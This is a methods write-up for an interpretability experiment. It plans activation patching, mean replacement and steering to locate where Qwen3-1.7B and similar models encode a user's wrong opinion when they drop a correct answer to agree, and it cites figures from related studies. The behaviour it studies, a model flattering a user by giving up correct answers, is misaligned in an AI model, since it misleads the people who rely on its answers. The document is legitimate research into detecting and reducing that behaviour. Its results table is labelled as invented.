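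Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time when the user objected. The models answered in free text, which is harder to grade. Searching the text for the right answer missed many switches, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains the right answer, "Mars".

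Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a good set of filters for choosing questions in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly when no opinion was given, still chose the right text after they swapped the answer letters or texts, and gave way to at least one wrong opinion. Llama-3.1-8B gave way on 32.8% of the questions that passed the first two filters. If Qwen3-1.7B passes those two on 60% of questions and gives way on a third of those, getting 100 usable questions will take about 500 candidates.

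After filtering, (A) should still be the right answer to half of the questions. A model that prefers (A) gives way more easily when the user suggests (A), so filtering can upset an initially even split. It's also worth checking that the two letters together receive at least half of the probability, the minimum that You and colleagues set for their response digits.

The filters leave only questions on which the model gives way, so the results don't cover questions on which it resists. The filters also set the initial rate of agreement at 100%, so an intervention can't raise it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, had the same problem with Qwen3-8B, which agreed with the user on every test prompt. Mean replacement of a set of heads had raised agreement in other models but couldn't raise it in Qwen3-8B. Patching the same heads still changed the logit difference by −0.31.

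### Choosing the site on half of the questions

The researcher puts 50 questions in a discovery set and 50 in a confirmation set, keeping all versions of a question in the same set, so that the choice of site doesn't inflate its measured effect.

On the discovery set, one sweep patches the final token's residual stream from the user-right run into the user-wrong run at each of the 28 layers. A second sweep does the same from the no-opinion run into the labels-swapped run. Neither prompt in the second sweep contains an opinion, so recovery there rises only once the final token carries the answer itself.

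Chen and colleagues used this comparison to separate the user's opinion from the model's answer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, patching from the no-opinion run into the wrong-opinion run began to restore the right answer around layer 12. In the labels-swapped run, patching had almost no effect until layer 17. Between those layers, the final token apparently carried the opinion but not yet the answer.

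The researcher then patches the output of each attention block at the final token. They pick the block with the highest recovery among the layers before the labels-swapped recovery passes 0.1. Suppose this is the block in layer 13. All three methods can act on its output at the final token, because adding a vector there is the same as adding it to the residual stream directly after the block.

### Patching from four donors

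On the confirmation set, the researcher patches this site from the user-right run into the user-wrong run, and then the reverse. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) shows that patching in either direction can change this behaviour. Patching from a run without an opinion reduced agreement in a Llama model by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%.

If patching the run with its own activation changes anything, the hook is probably reading or writing at the wrong place.

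A successful patch leaves open what the block carries, because the two prompts differ in two ways. The user names a different letter, and the user is right in one and wrong in the other. The difference matters, since two of the studies found heads with opposite effects on agreement:

- Chen and colleagues compared prompts with a wrong opinion to prompts with none. Setting a single head to zero raised Llama's accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points, while accuracy without an opinion fell by at most 6.
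- Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, and selected heads that also responded to false statements. Setting these heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong answers from 28% to 81%.

So Chen and colleagues probably found heads that carry the user's opinion, and Pandey found heads that carry an objection to it.

Patching from other questions can separate the two. The table assumes a target prompt in which the user wrongly names (B).

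| Donor prompt | User names | User is | If the site carries the letter | If it carries whether the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | A | Right | Moves towards A | Moves towards B |
| Another question | A | Wrong | Moves towards A | No change |
| Another question | B | Right | No change | Moves towards B |
| Another question | B | Wrong | No change | No change |

In the last column, the answer moves towards (B) because the patch brings in a signal that the user is right, and the user in the prompt still believes (B).

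The last row, the unrelated-donor control, replaces the activation with a normal one that has the same letter and the same status, so any effect comes from the disturbance or from the other question. In one test on 100 prompts, *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) reports that patching from the clean run recovered 70% of the answers, but a random source and zeros each recovered 52%, so most of the recovery didn't depend on what the clean run contained. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) found a much more specific effect. In all five models, patching from the same item gave a recovery near or above 1, while patching from different items gave a negative average recovery.

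Misaligned prompts can also make a patch look successful. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) patched Qwen3-1.7B from two donors with different cues and got almost the same effect from each (0.194 and 0.189). The patches had copied activations from the cue's tokens onto ordinary text. Patching only at the final token avoids this.

If patching fails when the donors are other questions, the result is harder to interpret, because the site may carry a reference such as "the option the user named", which later layers have to look up in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that, in questions without letters, copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question had only about a fifth of the effect of copying an answer head's output.

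### Mean replacement and control sites

The mean is taken over the 50 user-right and 50 user-wrong runs in the discovery set. Because this set is balanced, mean replacement should have about half the effect of patching under the additive model.

Replacing the block's output with this mean also removes any information it carries about the particular question. Patching keeps that information, because the question is the same in both versions. The researcher can therefore run a second replacement with the midpoint between the block's outputs on the two versions of the tested question. The midpoint removes the difference between the two opinions but keeps what the versions share. If only the overall mean has an effect, the model uses the block's output for something other than the opinion.

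The control sites are five other attention blocks, chosen before the test because their outputs vary about as much as those of the site being tested. Randomly chosen control sites can be too weak a comparison. Pandey compared the selected heads with random heads and with heads whose output weights were equally large. The table shows how much intervening on each set changed the logit difference.

| Model | Selected heads | Equally large weights | Random heads |
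|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |

Compared with random heads, the effect in Mistral looks highly specific. But heads with equally large weights produced over two-thirds of it.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses both kinds of control for patching. Its patches must have a larger effect than patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, and a larger effect than patching from a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens.

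### Steering at equal relative length

For each discovery question, the researcher subtracts the block's output when the user names (B) from its output when the user names (A), then averages the 50 differences. Adding the average vector should move the answer towards (A), and subtracting it should move the answer towards (B).

Subtracting the user-wrong average from the user-right average would give the wrong vector. The right answer is (A) in half of the questions and (B) in the other half, so the effects of the letters would cancel out and the vector would mainly represent whether the user is right.

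A vector should also work on questions that weren't used to make it. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that separates giving way from holding firm. On the 52 episodes used to make it, the direction ranked a case of giving way above a case of holding firm 81% of the time. On new questions, this fell to 53%, and guessing would give 50%. The letter the user names should be much easier to detect than giving way, because it appears in the prompt.

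The steering coefficient is 1, which leaves the vector at its natural size. If the vector has a length of 3 and the residual stream has a length of 60, the vector's relative length is 0.05. At each control layer, the researcher builds a vector in the same way and scales it to 0.05 of the stream's length there. Layers 5, 9 and 21 would make reasonable controls, though steering may well work at layer 21 because the final token already carries the answer by then.

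Steering experiments need to test both adding and subtracting the vector. In a sweep for sycophancy, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that steering at the layers with the strongest response seemed to make the model less sycophantic whether the vector was added or subtracted. Moving the model along an agreement scale can't alone explain that effect.

The control is twenty random vectors at each layer, each the same length as the real vector. It is a fairly weak control because a random vector is almost perpendicular to the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this in *SteerCheck* while steering Qwen3-14B against sycophancy. They matched the vectors by how much they changed predictions on unrelated text, rather than by length.

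| Vector | Effect on the logit difference | Share with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.23 | – |
| Random, 95th percentile | 2.35 | 0% |
| Shuffled, 95th percentile | 4.12 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues built the shuffled vectors from randomly swapped pairs, as Raj did. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, but all four had a similarity above 0.80 to it, so they were partly copies of the vector being tested. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily solve this, because the similarity depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction. So it makes sense to report each shuffled vector's similarity next to its effect.

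### Checking general ability

An intervention could reduce agreement simply by making the model worse at reading the prompt. The researcher therefore repeats mean replacement and steering on 200 questions about other subjects, with no opinion in the prompt. If no answer changes, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of change is about 2%.

Limiting the drop in accuracy on a benchmark only protects the abilities that its questions test. Raj chose steering coefficients that kept the estimated drop in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Of the 55 settings chosen, 44 met the same limit on new questions. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that Raj hadn't used to choose the settings, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Most of the individual drops were too uncertain to confirm, since the test had only 64 questions.

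### What the results might look like

Suppose the average logit difference on the confirmation set is +6 when the user is right and −2 when the user is wrong. The table shows invented results for interventions on the run where the user is wrong.

| Intervention | Recovery | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own activation | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| Patch: same question, user right | 0.32 | +0.6 |
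| Patch: another question, user wrongly names the right letter | 0.27 | +0.2 |
| Patch: unrelated donor | 0.02 | −1.8 |
| Overall mean | 0.15 | −0.8 |
| Midpoint of the two versions | 0.16 | −0.7 |
| Overall mean at control sites | 0.02 | −1.8 |
| Steering | 0.28 | +0.2 |
| Steering at control layers | 0.05 | −1.6 |
| Random vectors | 0.00 | −2.0 |

These results would agree well. Patching and steering have similar effects, and the effect of mean replacement is about half as large, as expected. The donor from another question works almost as well as the matched one, so the block mainly carries the letter. The methods would seem to disagree if one looked only at the average prompt's answer, because mean replacement leaves that answer wrong.

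If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the 95% interval for 50 questions is about ±0.08. A reasonable rule is to count a method as positive if its effect is reliably above both zero and its controls, after correction for the three main tests, and as negative only if the interval rules out a recovery of 0.1. An estimate of 0.06 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14 is inconclusive, so the experiment would need more questions.

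The whole experiment takes roughly 10,000 forward passes, which is feasible on a laptop.

### What each pattern of results allows

"Yes" for patching means that it worked in at least one direction.

| Patching | Mean replacement | Steering | Narrowest conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The site carries information about the opinion, and agreement partly depends on it | Describe the user's option in words instead of naming its letter, then patch single heads |
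| Yes | No | Yes | The site carries usable information, but replacing it alone doesn't reduce agreement | Replace several blocks together |
| Yes | Yes | No | The site matters, but this vector doesn't capture how | Patch only along the vector |
| Yes | No | No | Copying this state can change the answer | Patch along the vector, and replace several blocks together |
| No | Yes | No | The model needs something from the site, not necessarily the opinion | Use the midpoint, and repeat on prompts without an opinion |
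| No | Yes | Yes | The model needs something from the site, and a push there can change the answer | Use the midpoint, then patch along the vector |
| No | No | Yes | A push at this site can change the answer | Patch along the vector |
| No | No | No | No single intervention here has an effect of 0.1 or more | Patch several blocks together |

Even if all three methods give positive results, the site may carry just the last letter mentioned rather than an opinion. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the user describe an option without using its letter or wording, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects were the same as before, which is good evidence that these heads don't just copy a letter.

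Pandey found that patching can have a positive effect where mean replacement has a negative one. In Mistral-7B, patching the selected heads restored 19.4% of the gap and mean replacement had an effect of 12.9%. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching restored 13.1%, but mean replacement had an effect of −5.2%. Pandey attributes this to larger models having more backups. If so, replacing the backups together with the selected heads should reveal the effect. But backups don't easily explain Llama-3.3-70B, where mean replacement had an effect of −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads. Entering this as "no" in the table would be misleading, because the effect is sizeable and in the opposite direction.

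When steering changes the model's answer but patching doesn't, the researcher can distinguish two explanations by patching only the component along the steering vector. If the answer changes, the site carries a usable signal, and some other part of the block's output cancels it when the researcher patches the whole output. If the answer doesn't change, the two prompts probably differ too little along that direction to affect it, and steering works only because it adds a larger change than these prompts produce.
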